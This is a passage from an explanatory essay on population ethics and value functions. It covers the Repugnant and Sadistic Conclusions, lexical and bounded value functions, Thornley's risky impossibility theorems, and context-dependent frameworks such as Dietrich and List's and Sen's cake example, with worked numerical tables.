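where *c* is a fixed reference level and *f* is always positive and never falls as the population grows. For the total, *f*(*n*) is *n* and *c* is 0. For the average, *f*(*n*) is always 1. The critical-level formula uses *n* again, with *c* at 5, and the other two formulas use an *f* that levels off.

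This covers only equal populations, so Bossert and colleagues add a limit property. If enough people at one level of wellbeing join any group, the resulting population must be about as good as one of the same size with everyone at that level. They prove that any ranking of this kind that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion implies the Sadistic Conclusion and violates the Mere Addition Principle.

Such a ranking can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion in only two ways. One is to have a reference level above zero. Under the critical-level formula, adding one person at −10 to A leaves a score of 935, but adding 476 people at 3 instead brings the score below zero.

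The other way is to use an *f* that never exceeds some ceiling. When the population is so large that *f* has almost reached its ceiling, such as 1,000 people at 100 under the diminishing formula, adding one person at −10 hardly changes the average and reduces the score from about 10,000 to 9,989. Adding a million people at 3 instead pulls the average down almost to 3, and because *f* can barely increase, the score falls to about 310.

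The theorem covers some rankings that Arrhenius's 2000 theorem does not. One of them multiplies median welfare, instead of average welfare, by a function *f* that has a ceiling. The new proof applies to this ranking because it satisfies the limit property, but Arrhenius's proof does not, because the ranking violates Minimal Non-Extreme Priority, the condition about making up for one slightly bad life with excellent ones.

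### Functions that avoid both conclusions

Rankings that the theorem doesn't cover can avoid both conclusions. Bossert and colleagues construct one that places every one-person population above every larger one and uses total welfare for all other comparisons. Nobody would adopt this ranking, but it shows that the theorem depends on the assumption that *f* never decreases.

The philosopher Theodore Sider described a more serious example, geometrism, in 1991. It gives the best-off person full weight, the next 0.99, the next 0.9801, and so on, and weights lives below zero separately, starting with the worst. Extra good lives can then only add value, although the total weight has an upper limit. A scores about 956, A+ about 1,056 and Z about 300, so under geometrism A+ is better than A, and Z is worse than A+.

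Geometrism violates the limit property, because a few very well-off people keep their large weights however many others join them. As a result, it favours inequality. One person at 99 and another at 0.6 rank above two people at 50, despite having less total welfare. Spears and Stefánsson report that Sider himself rejected the view because of implications like this.

Sakamoto found a function that avoids both conclusions without favouring inequality. It also satisfies strong Pareto, treats everyone alike, and is continuous within each population size. A simple version is

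V = 100 × (1 − e^(−S/1000)) + G.

Here S is total welfare and G is the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of everyone's welfare levels, except that G is 0 if anyone's welfare is zero or below. The first part of the function is always below 100. A scores about 163, A+ about 88 and Z about 98. If everyone is at level 3, G is 3, so a population of any size scores below 103 and cannot outrank A. Adding good lives raises S, while adding bad lives lowers S and reduces G to 0, so adding bad lives is never better than adding good ones.

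Sakamoto considers this drawback unacceptable. He imagines a "galactic utopia" of trillions of happy people, which a single extra person at zero would ruin. In the version above, a trillion people at 1,000 score about 1,100. With one more person at zero, they score no more than 100, which is less than the 110 that one person at 100 scores alone. If the extra person had 0.001 instead, the score would stay at about 1,100. So one person's fall from 0.001 to 0 can outweigh any gain to everyone else, although the function is mathematically continuous.

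He then proves that even this approach cannot meet a stronger demand. We might want to avoid the Sadistic Conclusion and also ensure that adding a better group to a population is never worse than adding a worse one. No continuous ordering that satisfies strong Pareto and a mild preference for equality can both meet this condition and avoid the weak repugnant conclusion. The proof assumes only that someone could be added to at least one population without making it better or worse.

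Sakamoto thinks this leaves two acceptable kinds of function. Critical-level formulas meet the condition about adding groups but imply the weak repugnant conclusion. Other functions avoid that conclusion by making the value of an added group depend on who else exists. His examples include the rank-additive rules that Marcus Pivato studied in 2020. These rules add up a contribution from each person, which can depend on the person's rank as well as their welfare. The rank-discounted formula is one such rule.

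The results of rules of this kind depend on whom we include in the ranking. As Spears and Budolfson note, Pivato distinguishes populations that list only people who exist from those that also list possible people who never exist, at a welfare level of zero. Suppose there are 1,000 possible people and we rank them all. In A, 990 of them are at zero and take the lowest ranks, so A's rank-discounted score falls from 947 to about 0.05. A+ and Z still score 99 and 297. Adding a life worth living now counts as raising someone from zero, so it can never make things worse. But the extra weight for the worst-off, which had kept Z below A, now puts Z far above it.

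### Adding people whom the choice does not affect

Sakamoto's function avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only when everyone in the populations compared has welfare above zero. If we add the same person at zero to both A and Z, the geometric mean becomes zero in both scores, so the function ranks them by total welfare alone, with Z at 95 and A at 63. Since some people in history have surely had lives not worth living, the function would rank the options in every real choice by total welfare.

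Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant conclusions*, argue that many other formulas also imply a form of the Repugnant Conclusion. The usual definition compares excellent lives with drab ones when nobody else exists. Their wider definition allows a background population, which is the same whichever group we add. A ranking implies the Repugnant Conclusion in this sense if, for any group of excellent lives, there is some background population to which adding enough drab lives would be better than adding the excellent ones.

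With a background population of a million people at level 1, adding the ten people from A raises the average to about 1.0010, while adding the thousand from Z raises it to about 1.0020. The average function therefore ranks Z above A, and so does the diminishing function, which behaves like the average at this population size. Both rank adding ten people at −100 together with 2,000 people at 3 higher still, because this raises the average to about 1.0030.

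An average value function can rank adding many barely worthwhile lives above adding fewer, better ones, even when a total value function does not. Spears and Budolfson consider a background of ten people at −10, to which we can add either ten people at 9 or 10,000 people at one millionth. Adding the 10,000 gives the higher average (about −0.01, against −0.5), but adding the ten gives the higher total (−10, against −99.99).

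Their theorem applies to any complete and transitive ranking that ignores people's identities, has a strict version of the limit property, and meets at least one of two further conditions. Both conditions concern populations in which everyone has the same welfare. One is that a population with positive welfare is better than another if it is both larger and better off. The other is that any population with positive welfare is better than any population with negative welfare. Every such ranking implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion in the wider sense, so for some background population, adding terrible lives and enough drab ones is better than adding excellent lives. The proof uses a very large background population that is slightly worse off than the drab lives. Adding a few excellent lives barely changes the welfare level of the whole population, while adding a vast number of drab lives can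 raise it.

Spears and Budolfson defend the wider definition by pointing out that every real decision has a background, even if it is only the people who have already died. They see no reason why distant or dead people should make it acceptable to create drab lives instead of excellent ones. Sakamoto doubts that the wider conclusion is always counterintuitive and objects that many acceptable rankings fail the two further conditions.

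One reason for his doubt might be that Parfit's Z contains no excellent lives, so choosing it means losing the best things in life. If the background already contained many excellent lives, choosing Z would not have that result. But the backgrounds that lead the average to favor Z are full of lives even worse than those in Z. When everyone else is at level 1, the choice between A and Z decides whether any excellent lives exist. An egalitarian might still prefer Z because adding A would increase inequality, but the average gives no weight to equality. The wider definition is therefore fair to the average and to the diminishing formula.

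This argument does not work against the critical-level formula in the same way, because a background population adds the same amount to both scores, so Spears and Budolfson use a different comparison. At a critical level of 5, ten people at −100 and one at 3 score −1,052, while ten people at 100 and 2,003 people at 4 score −1,053. The formula ranks the first population higher, although everyone in it is worse off than everyone in the second. This ranking is terrible, but the example is really another form of the Sadistic Conclusion, because it depends on lives at 4 counting against a population. In the Repugnant Conclusion, the trouble is that such lives count in a population's favour.

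The objection to the rank-discounted formula is that it can favor adding a smaller group of people with worse lives. Suppose ten people each have a well-being of 10,000. Adding one person at 1 gives a higher score than adding two people at 100, because two newcomers push the ten further up the ranking, where their well-being counts for less. This verdict is also hard to accept, but it isn't a case of greater numbers making up for lower quality of life.

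To include maximin and similar rankings, Spears and Budolfson extend the definition further, so that tiny benefits to existing people can replace extra drab lives. Suppose a thousand people are at −101. We can raise each of them to −100 and create ten more people at −100, or leave them as they are and create ten people at 100. Maximin prefers the first option because the worst-off are slightly better off. The extended definition counts this preference as repugnant, but the objection is the familiar one that maximin gives the worst-off too much priority.

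Spears and Budolfson conclude that since every leading formula has some repugnant implication, population ethics should not require avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. The argument works against people who reject the total because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion and adopt the average or a diminishing formula instead. It is weaker against the other formulas, because their faults differ in kind and someone may reasonably find one worse than another. Even a shared fault can be more serious in a formula that has it against every background, as the total does, than in one that has it only against some.

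For practical decisions, Spears and Budolfson suggest testing whether a policy is best under several formulas. For example, rank discounting with a factor close to 1 should usually agree with a critical-level formula. When the formulas disagree, the test does not show which one to follow.

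## Ranking some goods above any amount of others

The formulas in the previous section represent a person's welfare as a single number. A lexical value function gives each life two numbers instead, so that no amount of lesser goods can add up to a greater one.

The philosopher Roger Crisp imagined a soul choosing between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will die at seventy-seven, and the life of an oyster that feels only mild pleasure but can live as long as the soul likes. Many people think that each extra day makes the oyster's life slightly better, but that no number of days would make it as good as Haydn's.

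To capture both judgements, we can describe a life by a pair (*h*, *l*), where *h* measures higher goods such as love, autonomy and meaning, and *l* measures lower goods such as mild pleasure. We add up each number across the population. The population with the greater total of higher goods is better, and lower goods only break ties. If Haydn's life is (1, 0) and an oyster's life is (0, 5), a trillion oysters total (0, 5 trillion) and rank below one Haydn. Thornley (2021) calls this ranking lexical totalism in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology*.

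Suppose that in Parfit's three populations only the excellent lives contain a higher good:

| Population | Lives | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 at (1, 50) | (10, 500) |
| A+ | 10 at (1, 51), 990 at (0, 1) | (10, 1,500) |
| Z | 1,000 at (0, 3) | (0, 3,000) |

Lexical totalism ranks A+ first, then A, then Z. Adding lives worth living always improves a population, as it does under the plain total, but no number of drab lives can outrank A. Lexical totalism also avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, because adding good lives raises the total and adding bad lives lowers it.

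Giving Haydn's life infinite value would not work as well, because a one per cent chance of his life would then also have infinite expected value and would count as equal to certainty. With pairs, the certainty of Haydn's life has an expected value of (1, 0). This correctly ranks above a one per cent chance of his life with the oyster's life otherwise, which has an expected value of (0.01, 4.95).

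### The assumption behind Arrhenius's proofs

Arrhenius's theorems seem to rule out a ranking this attractive, but they assume finite fine-grainedness, meaning that a finite series of slight differences connects any two welfare levels. Under General Non-Extreme Priority and Non-Elitism, enough gains to other people make up for one person's slight fall in welfare. The proof of the sixth theorem applies these two conditions repeatedly until the slight falls add up to a huge one.

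In lexical totalism, a difference is slight only if it leaves the higher goods unchanged. Taking lower goods away from Haydn leads from (1, 0) to (1, −1), (1, −2) and so on, but never to a life without the higher good. The proof requires a step that lowers the first number from 1 to 0, and the two conditions do not cover that step because it is not slight.

Arrhenius defended the assumption by arguing that differences in welfare cannot be infinitely fine. Carlson (2015), in *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics*, replies that this shows at most that each welfare level has a next level above and below it. If levels are pairs of whole numbers, ranked by the first number and then by the second, the next level above (0, 1) is (0, 2), but infinitely many levels lie between (0, 1) and (1, 0).

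Carlson and Thomas noticed that lexical totalism meets all five conditions of the sixth theorem. Raising one person from a drab life to an excellent one makes up for anyone's slight fall, because the fall costs only lower goods. If worse-off people rise to the level of someone who has fallen slightly, either each gains a higher good, and one such gain outweighs the fall, or they gain only lower goods, and enough of these gains can outweigh it. Adding ten excellent lives at (1, 0) is better than adding ten terrible lives at (−1, 0) and any number of drab ones, because drab lives cannot raise the total of higher goods. The other two conditions hold because better lives always produce a greater total.

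Lexical totalism is therefore a counterexample to the sixth theorem. Thornley, following Carlson, reaches these verdicts on all six:

| Theorem | Condition that relies on small steps | Does lexical totalism meet every condition? |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough people one small step lower are at least as good | Yes |
| Second | Inequality Aversion | No |
| Third | Inequality Aversion | No |
| Fourth, fifth and sixth | General Non-Extreme Priority and a form of Non-Elitism | Yes |

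Inequality Aversion supports levelling when enough worse-off people gain. Thornley applies it to a population of Haydns and oysters. If enough oysters live for ninety-nine years, the condition implies that it is worth turning every Haydn into a hundred-year oyster to give each of those oysters one more year. This implication is easy to doubt. Arrhenius derived the condition from Non-Elitism, but his derivation uses the same series of small steps. Carlson adds that the condition has little to do with equality, because the plain total meets it while giving equality no weight. Lexical totalism also gives equality no weight, but it fails the condition.

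The case for sharing can also be made without so general a condition. *Mere Addition and the Separateness of Persons* (Rendall 2012) gives an example in which Robinson has a good life and a million sweatshop workers have lives barely worth living. If Robinson joins them at work, everyone can have heating, a padded chair and a radio. Lexical totalism ranks this as a change for the worse, because Robinson loses the only higher good. Rendall accepts that one good life is better than any number of sweatshop lives when we compare them directly, just as he would choose seventy good years for himself over seventy million in the sweatshop. But he thinks this does not justify Robinson in refusing the workers their heating, because the sweatshop lives are the only ones they have.

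Rendall concludes that adding the workers made things worse, because their arrival created an inequality that it would be better to remove, even if Robinson lost his good life as a result. Like many earlier solutions, his therefore rejects mere addition, and lexical priority alone does not resolve the paradox. Lexical totalism adds up higher goods in the same way within a life and between lives, so it cannot represent the distinction he draws between the two.

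### Whether welfare has gaps

The case for finite fine-grainedness is that higher goods seem to come in small amounts. A life can contain one fewer conversation with a friend, or one less afternoon of freedom. If each loss lowers welfare only slightly, enough of them will lead from Haydn's life to one with no higher goods.

We can construct a similar sequence for pain by starting with a life that consists of one second of barely noticeable pain, lengthening it by half a second at a time, and then making the pain slightly more intense at each step. After finitely many steps we reach decades of agony. If no number of mildly painful lives is as bad as one life of agony, lexical totalism must draw a line somewhere in the sequence. Ten billion lives just before the line would then be less bad than one life just after it, although the pain is almost the same. Thornley describes the corresponding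 problem for good lives in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*. A lexical view must either rank some good life above any number of slightly worse ones or leave the ranking of populations radically incomplete.

Carlson argues that rejecting gaps has strange results too. He imagines a life containing only one second of mild pleasure, then two seconds, then three, with each second adding the same amount of welfare. If equal small steps could bridge any difference in welfare, some such life would be at least as good as the best life you can imagine. One could avoid this result by saying that later seconds add less and less welfare, so that their total never passes a certain limit. Carlson finds this implausible because, however long the life already is, enough further seconds should together add as much welfare as extending it from one second to two did.

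He suggests that the gap appears when a life gains a new kind of good. More pleasure always improves a life of pure pleasure, but the life cannot become excellent without something like friendship, knowledge or purpose. Adding one of these is not an arbitrarily small improvement. An opponent can reply that a friendship may begin with one short conversation. The philosopher Jacob Nebel offers a better explanation, which is that welfare may depend mainly on whether a life is meaningful at all, even if meaning comes in small amounts.

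The word "meaningful", like "heap", has no sharp boundary. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in population ethics*, argues that some impossibility theorems have little more force than sorites arguments, such as the argument that a single grain of sand is a heap because removing one grain never destroys a heap. The comparison shows that small steps can add up to a large difference even when we can't say where it arises. However, the exact boundary of a heap matters little, whereas on a lexical view the boundary of a meaningful life determines whether one life outweighs ten billion.

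A threshold is also less helpful for pain, because the lives in the pain sequence contain nothing except pain. Slightly more pain might sometimes deprive a person of a much larger good, such as the ability to think or to love, but these lives have no such good to lose.

A designer might therefore give priority only to higher goods and count all suffering as a loss of lower goods. If a life of agony is (0, −100), one Haydn and a billion such lives total (1, −100 billion), which ranks above an empty world. To avoid this terrible result, a lexical totalist has to treat agony as a higher bad and accept the line in the pain sequence. Even then, one Haydn and a trillion slightly bad lives at (0, −1) rank above an empty world.

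The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* describes how a bad could be worse than any number of milder ones without a sharp break anywhere between them. In a sequence of one mild pain, then one, two and three seconds of agony, enough instances of each bad could be worse than the next, though no number of mild pains would be as bad as three seconds of agony. But if a thousand mild pains are worse than one second of agony, three thousand should be worse than three seconds. To deny this, we have to say that a pain matters less when there are many others, so we can no longer simply add up the pains of different people.

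### Small probabilities in place of small steps

Thornley proves a theorem that holds whether or not welfare has gaps. He observes that even if it does, the probability of crossing one can increase in steps as small as we like. He also argues that real choices are always between prospects, options that might lead to any of several populations. For example, a minister who lowers the cost of childcare cannot know exactly who will be born.

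His version of the sixth theorem keeps Egalitarian Dominance, Weak Non-Sadism and Weak Quality Addition. It replaces the other two conditions with these:

- Risky General Non-Extreme Priority: for some fixed increase in the risk that one person falls to the next level down, the result is at least as good if enough other people rise from lives barely worth living to excellent lives.
- Risky Non-Elitism: for some fixed increase in the risk that one person falls to the next level down, the result is at least as good if enough worse-off people rise to that lower level.

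There may be a gap between one level and the next one down. The increase in risk must be one divided by a whole number, such as one in a thousand, but it can be as small as one in 10¹⁰⁰. A coin with that chance of landing heads, tossed a million times every millisecond since the Big Bang, would almost certainly never have landed heads. Thornley thinks it is very hard to deny that enough benefits to other people could make up for such a small risk.

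For example, suppose Clara's life is (1, 0), the next level down is (0, 3), and a billion other people are at (0, 2). Suppose also that Risky Non-Elitism allows a one-in-a-thousand increase in Clara's risk if a million people rise to (0, 3).

| Increases in risk | Clara's chance of losing the higher good | People who have risen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 500 | 50% | 500 million |
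| 1,000 | 100% | 1 billion |

Each increase leads to a prospect at least as good as the one before. By transitivity, the last prospect, in which Clara is certain to lose the higher good and a billion people each gain one unit of lower goods, is at least as good as the first. This is Non-Elitism across the gap. The same reasoning restores General Non-Extreme Priority, and Arrhenius's proof then works without assuming finite fine-grainedness. The ranking of prospects must be transitive, but it need not be complete.

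Thornley adapts the other five theorems in similar ways. In the second, Risky Non-Elitism replaces Inequality Aversion and implies it, so appealing to doubts about Haydn and the oysters no longer avoids the theorem.

Lexical totalism fails Risky Non-Elitism at the first increase, because the expected amount of higher goods drops from 1 to 0.999 and no number of lower goods can make up for this. In an online discussion of the paper, Ben West suggested that supporters of lexical priority would accept this result. He thought that someone who prefers one apple to any number of oranges would also prefer any chance of an apple to any chance of an orange. Thornley replied with a choice between two options. The first is an apple and many bananas for certain. The second is many oranges for certain, plus an apple that has a tiny chance of turning out to be another orange. If oranges are better than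 bananas, the second option seems better, even to someone who would not trade an apple for any number of oranges.

West's position is consistent, but it would make lower goods almost irrelevant in practice, because nearly everything we do slightly changes the chance that someone will gain or lose a higher good. On this view, heating a million homes would make things worse if it raised one person's risk of losing their autonomy by one in 10¹⁰⁰ and didn't affect anyone else's higher goods.

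### A bounded value for lower goods

In the same discussion, Michael St. Jules proposed a function that keeps lexical priority under certainty but allows trade-offs under risk:

V = *h* + arctan(*l*)/π

Here *h* and *l* are totals for the whole population, and *h* is always a whole number. The arctangent of any number lies between −π/2 and π/2, so lower goods contribute between −½ and ½ to V. No change in lower goods can make up for the certain loss of one unit of higher goods, so the function ranks populations exactly as lexical totalism does.

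We rank prospects by the expected value of V. Suppose the population's total is (1, 0), and we can add 10 units of lower goods by accepting a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing the higher good. The expected value rises from 1 to about 1.467, so the risk is worth taking. But the sequence of increases in Clara's risk cannot continue to certainty, because lower goods, starting from zero, can add at most ½ to V no matter how many we add. They therefore cannot justify a risk above 50 per cent.

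The function meets the conditions of the original sixth theorem but fails Risky Non-Elitism, which requires a single exchange to be acceptable whoever else exists. If the population already has a million units of lower goods, any number of further units will raise V by less than 0.0000004, so they cannot justify even a one-in-a-million risk of losing a unit of higher goods. For any particular population, some smaller risk would be acceptable, but no risk is small enough for every population.

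Thornley pointed out that the function meets only weaker conditions, in which the acceptable risk can vary with the circumstances. St. Jules replied that requiring the same exchange everywhere isn't very intuitive, although the theorem relies heavily on it, and that requiring it for every background population strongly favours adding up welfare. Thornley agreed. This is a good reply to the claim that the risky conditions are undeniable. It is hard to deny that a tiny risk to Clara can be worth taking, but this judgement concerns one population at a time, and the function is consistent with it.

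The function has other drawbacks. It ranks 100 units of lower goods for certain above an even chance of a billion units or none, since the expected values of V are about 0.497 and 0.25. It also preserves lexical priority only if higher goods come in whole units. If someone could lose a tenth of a unit of higher goods, enough lower goods could make up for a sure loss of that size. The function therefore depends on the gaps in welfare that Thornley's theorem was designed to do without.

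The acceptable risk to Clara also depends on the pleasures of people she will never meet, including those who died long ago. History already contains so many lower goods that the function would assign almost no value to any more. A designer could divide *l* by a very large number before taking the arctangent, but the number would have to be at least comparable to the lower goods of everyone who will ever live. The designer has to explain why unaffected people should make a difference, as with the population-dependent exchange rates that could block Arrhenius's original proofs. Thornley prefers the plain total and accepts even the Very Repugnant Conclusion, because he thinks every alternative is worse.

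## How context-specific attribute functions work

Most of the value functions discussed so far use the same formula everywhere. A designer can instead let the formula respond to the situation in which someone is choosing. In its simplest form, the value of option x in context K is

V(x, K) = *w*₁(K) × *a*₁(x, K) + *w*₂(K) × *a*₂(x, K) + …

Here *a*₁(x, K) is how much of attribute 1 option x has in context K, and *w*₁(K) is the weight of one unit of that attribute in K. The sum includes every attribute that counts in K, and the permissible options are those with the highest value.

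Context can enter this formula in three places. First, it can determine which attributes count. *What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) mentions theories that consider welfare in some contexts and people's entitlements in others. For example, a relief agency might distribute food by need alone, while a court dividing an estate considers only what each heir is entitled to.

Context can also determine the degree to which an option has an attribute. A payment of 10 satisfies an heir with a right to 8 but not one with a right to 12.

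Finally, context can determine how much an attribute weighs. Dietrich and List describe a theory on which parents should promote every child's welfare but give their own child's welfare twice the weight. Suppose one plan gives Alfie a welfare level of 6 and Bertie 3, while another gives Alfie 4 and Bertie 6. Alfie's parent should value the plans at 15 and 14, and Bertie's parent should value them at 12 and 16. The context includes who is choosing, so the two parents should choose different plans.

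A change in any of these places can often produce the same verdicts. Ignoring an attribute has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, and doubling its weight has the same effect as doubling its levels. In the case of the two parents, we could replace each child's welfare with "the welfare of the chooser's child" and "the welfare of the other child", and fix the weights at 2 and 1. Dietrich and List prove that we can remove context-dependent weights from all but a special class of theories without changing any verdict. We can also always replace a changing list of relevant properties with a fixed one, though some properties on the fixed list may have to depend on the context. Verdicts alone therefore don't show where context enters a theory, and designers who choose between these versions are choosing how to explain the same verdicts.

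The formula is written as a sum only to keep the explanation simple. Dietrich and List treat adding up weights as a special case, and their framework also covers theories in which an attribute's effect depends on which other attributes accompany it. In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, the fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason against it, but can be a reason for it when the act is a protest against a law that interferes in private life.

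In *The Reasons Aggregation Theorem*, Wedgwood argues that reasons combine by addition, given several premises, including that every reason for an action rests on some value. An apparent counterexample is that heat and rain are each a reason not to run, but together they may be a weaker reason than either alone, because rain makes the heat easier to bear. Wedgwood replies that we should add up values, not the facts we call reasons. Heat and rain both matter because they affect how unpleasant the run would be, so only that unpleasantness belongs in the sum.

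### Relevant properties and how they weigh

Dietrich and List start from verdicts about what people may do. A rightness function states which of the available options are permissible in each context. It records what a moral theory tells people to do, but not why. To represent the theory's reasons, Dietrich and List add two components:

- The relevance function states which properties matter in each context.
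- The weighing relation compares sets of properties and states which sets outweigh or tie with which others.

An option is permissible if its set of relevant properties outweighs or ties with that of every available option. In utilitarianism, for instance, the only relevant properties are amounts of total welfare, and larger amounts outweigh smaller ones.

Some properties depend only on the option, such as whether a meal is vegetarian. Others depend only on the context, such as whether the menu offers at least two dishes. Relational properties depend on both, so the same meal can have the most calories on one menu but not on another.

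Relational properties can turn a cycle of verdicts into a consistent ranking. In a case that Dietrich and List take from Voorhoeve, we can cure one young person of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion people from a very slight impairment. Suppose the total welfare of these options is 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000, respectively. Many people would help the 10,000 instead of the one, and the billions instead of the 10,000, but the one instead of the billions.

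To explain these judgements, Dietrich and List introduce a property they call disrespect. An option is disrespectful if one person would lose far more from it than anyone would lose from some available alternative. Helping the billions is disrespectful if we could save the dying person, but not if the only alternative is helping the 10,000. If disrespect lowers an option's value by 20,000, helping the billions is worth −5,000 when we could save the dying person instead, and 15,000 otherwise. This gives all three verdicts, even though the ranking of sets of properties is transitive.

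As with limited aggregation, whether we should help the 10,000 or the billions depends on whether we can save the dying person. Calling an option disrespectful explains this only if we have an independent reason to think it is disrespectful.

Dietrich and List also prove a theorem about which rightness functions their framework can represent, given a list of properties that might be relevant. A rightness function has a representation exactly when it always meets the following condition. Suppose an option x is available in a context and, for each option y available there, there is some context in which an option with exactly x's properties is permissible and an option with exactly y's properties is available. Then x must be permissible in the original context.

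The theorem does not require the weighing relation to be complete or transitive. Suppose x, y and z each have one fixed property, and a theory forbids y whenever x is available but permits everything else. Then x must outweigh y, while z ties with both. The framework allows this, but fixed numbers cannot represent it, because x and y would both have the same value as z and therefore as each other.

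Dietrich and List also allow moral dilemmas, in which no option is permissible. A theory might forbid murder even when murder is the only option. The formula at the start of this section cannot represent such a theory, because at least one option in any finite set has the highest value.

### Sen's slices of cake

Sen's best-known example of context-dependence concerns table manners. A host offers you a large, a medium and a small slice of cake. Taking the largest would be greedy, so you may take either of the others. But if the host offers only the medium and small slices, the medium one is the largest, so you may take only the small one.

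No fixed ranking of the slices gives both verdicts. On the plate with three slices, the medium and small slices must tie, because both are permissible. On the plate with two, the small slice must rank above the medium one. A single relational attribute, "largest on offer", solves the problem if it has a weight of −1:

| Slice | Value on the plate with three | Value on the plate with two |
|---|---|---|
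| Large | −1 | not offered |
| Medium | 0 | −1 |
| Small | 0 | 0 |

Suppose you also like cake. The large, medium and small slices are worth 3, 2 and 1 to you, and taking the largest on offer subtracts 5. When all three are available, their values are −2, 2 and 1, so you should take the medium slice. Without the large slice, the medium slice is the largest on offer. The values of the remaining two are then −3 and 1, so you should take the small one.

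These choices look inconsistent to someone who knows only the sizes of the slices. Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without considering something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

The example also shows how Dietrich and List's theorem depends on the list of properties. If the list contains only sizes, the polite verdicts fail the condition. The medium slice is permissible on the full plate, where the small slice is also available, so it would have to be permissible on the smaller plate too. Adding "largest on offer" to the list removes the problem, because the medium slice then has different properties on the two plates.

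We could get the same verdicts by changing which sizes count. On the full plate, only the property of being large would count against an option, and on the smaller plate, only the property of being medium would. But these rules don't cover a plate of four slices, whereas "largest on offer" does. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, similarly argue that their framework can help predict choices in unobserved contexts, because properties can occur in new combinations.

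### Rewriting moral theories as "bring about the best"

Philosophers have a related method called consequentializing, which means finding a ranking of outcomes under which consequentialism gives the same verdicts as another moral theory. In the simplest form of consequentialism, an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. Suppose a theory requires us to obey the Ten Commandments because God wills it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains that a consequentialist can reach the same verdicts by ranking outcomes in which the agent breaks no commandment above those in which the agent breaks one. In general, the method is to rank the outcome of every permissible act above that of every impermissible alternative.

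Some theories require different rankings for different people. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. According to common sense, he should keep his promise. But if broken promises are equally bad whoever breaks them, two are worse than one, so the best outcome is the one in which Abe breaks his. Abe's ranking can match common sense only if it gives special weight to his own promises. Similarly, *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes turning an absolute ban on lying into a rule that each person should assign infinite disvalue to their own lies.

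According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people consequentialize for different reasons. Some want to keep what they find compelling in consequentialism without its unwelcome verdicts. Others hope to show that the difference between consequentialism and its rivals is unimportant, or to apply the mathematics of decision theory to duties under uncertainty. Muñoz (2020) objects in *The Rejection of Consequentializing* that consequentialism is compelling because of an outcome-based view of action, which leaves no room for a distinction between killing and letting die. A ranking that treats killing as worse may give more acceptable verdicts, but it undermines the reason for wanting a consequentialist theory.

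Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, proves that the method has limits. He defines consequentialism as the view that there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking of possible worlds, and that an act is right exactly when it leads to a world at least as good as any available alternative. A possible world is a complete way things could be. Assuming that each choice involves finitely many worlds, a theory fits this definition exactly when it meets three conditions:

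- Agent neutrality: if two people face the same options, the same ones are permissible for both.
- No moral dilemmas: at least one option is always permissible.
- Brown's dominance: if x is permissible and y is not when both are available, then y is never permissible when x is available.

The third condition is different from the usual dominance requirement, which says that an option better on every relevant attribute is better overall.

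To prove that the conditions are sufficient, Brown constructs a ranking from choices between two worlds. He counts x as at least as good as y if x is permissible when only those two are available. This ranks every pair, because at least one of the two is always permissible.

The ranking is also transitive. Suppose that x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, but x is not at least as good as z. When only x and z are available, z is permissible and x is not. By Brown's dominance, x is impermissible when all three are available. If y were permissible among the three, x would be impermissible whenever y was available, but x is permissible when only x and y are available. So y is impermissible among the three too, and the same reasoning rules out z. Nothing is then permissible, which violates the ban on moral dilemmas.

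Satisficing utilitarianism, which permits any option with at least 80 per cent of the total welfare of the best alternative, violates Brown's dominance. Suppose three worlds have 100, 80 and 120 units of welfare. The threshold is 96, so only the worlds with 100 and 120 units are permissible. If a world with 60 units replaces the one with 120, the threshold falls to 80, and the world with 80 units becomes permissible. Under Brown's dominance, the world with 100 units should rule out the world with 80 in both cases, because it is available both times.

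The rules of politeness fail the same condition. When only the medium and small slices are available, the small one is permissible and the medium one is not, yet both are permissible when the large slice is also available. Context-specific functions can represent both theories, so they can represent moral views that no fixed value function can.

Brown considers letting goodness depend on the agent or the available options, but he argues that there would then be no single ranking. We could add 1,000 to the value of every slice on the smaller plate without changing any verdict. The verdicts don't determine whether taking the small slice from that plate is better than taking it from the full one, so many overall rankings fit them equally well. This is a good objection to the claim that such functions measure a single good that everyone ought to maximise, but it does not show that their verdicts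 are wrong. In *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, Howard disputes Brown's conclusion about agents, arguing that a theory can use the same values for everyone and still limit what each agent may do.

### A function that can represent anything

The freedom to describe contexts and attributes however we like creates a serious problem. We could use a single attribute that has level 1 if an option is permissible in its context and level 0 if it is not. The formula would then reproduce any set of verdicts, provided that every context has at least one permissible option. It could represent a theory that allows guests to take the largest slice only on Tuesdays.

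Dietrich and List prove a similar result about their own framework. If the list of properties includes very specific ones, such as "being the medium slice on this particular plate", the framework can represent every possible rightness function. Redescribing the options has much the same effect. If taking the medium slice from a plate of two counts as a different option from taking it from a plate of three, no option occurs in more than one context, so one ranking can fit all the verdicts, but only because it lists them in another form.

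We can measure how much each method rules out by counting the verdicts it can produce. With three slices of cake, a host can offer three different pairs or all three slices. If at least one slice is always permissible, there are 3 possible verdicts for each pair and 7 for the full plate, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 7 = 189 combinations. The table shows how many of these each kind of value function can produce:

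| What the function can use | Combinations it can produce |
|---|---|
| "Largest on offer" alone | 3 |
| Size (3, 2 or 1) and "largest on offer", with fixed weights | 11 |
| Any fixed value for each slice | 13 |
| A separate value for each slice on each plate | 189 |

The polite verdicts are among the 3 and the 11, but not the 13. A function with two well-chosen attributes can therefore explain politeness while ruling out most other combinations. A function with a separate value for every slice on every plate also fits the polite verdicts, but it would fit any other verdicts equally well.

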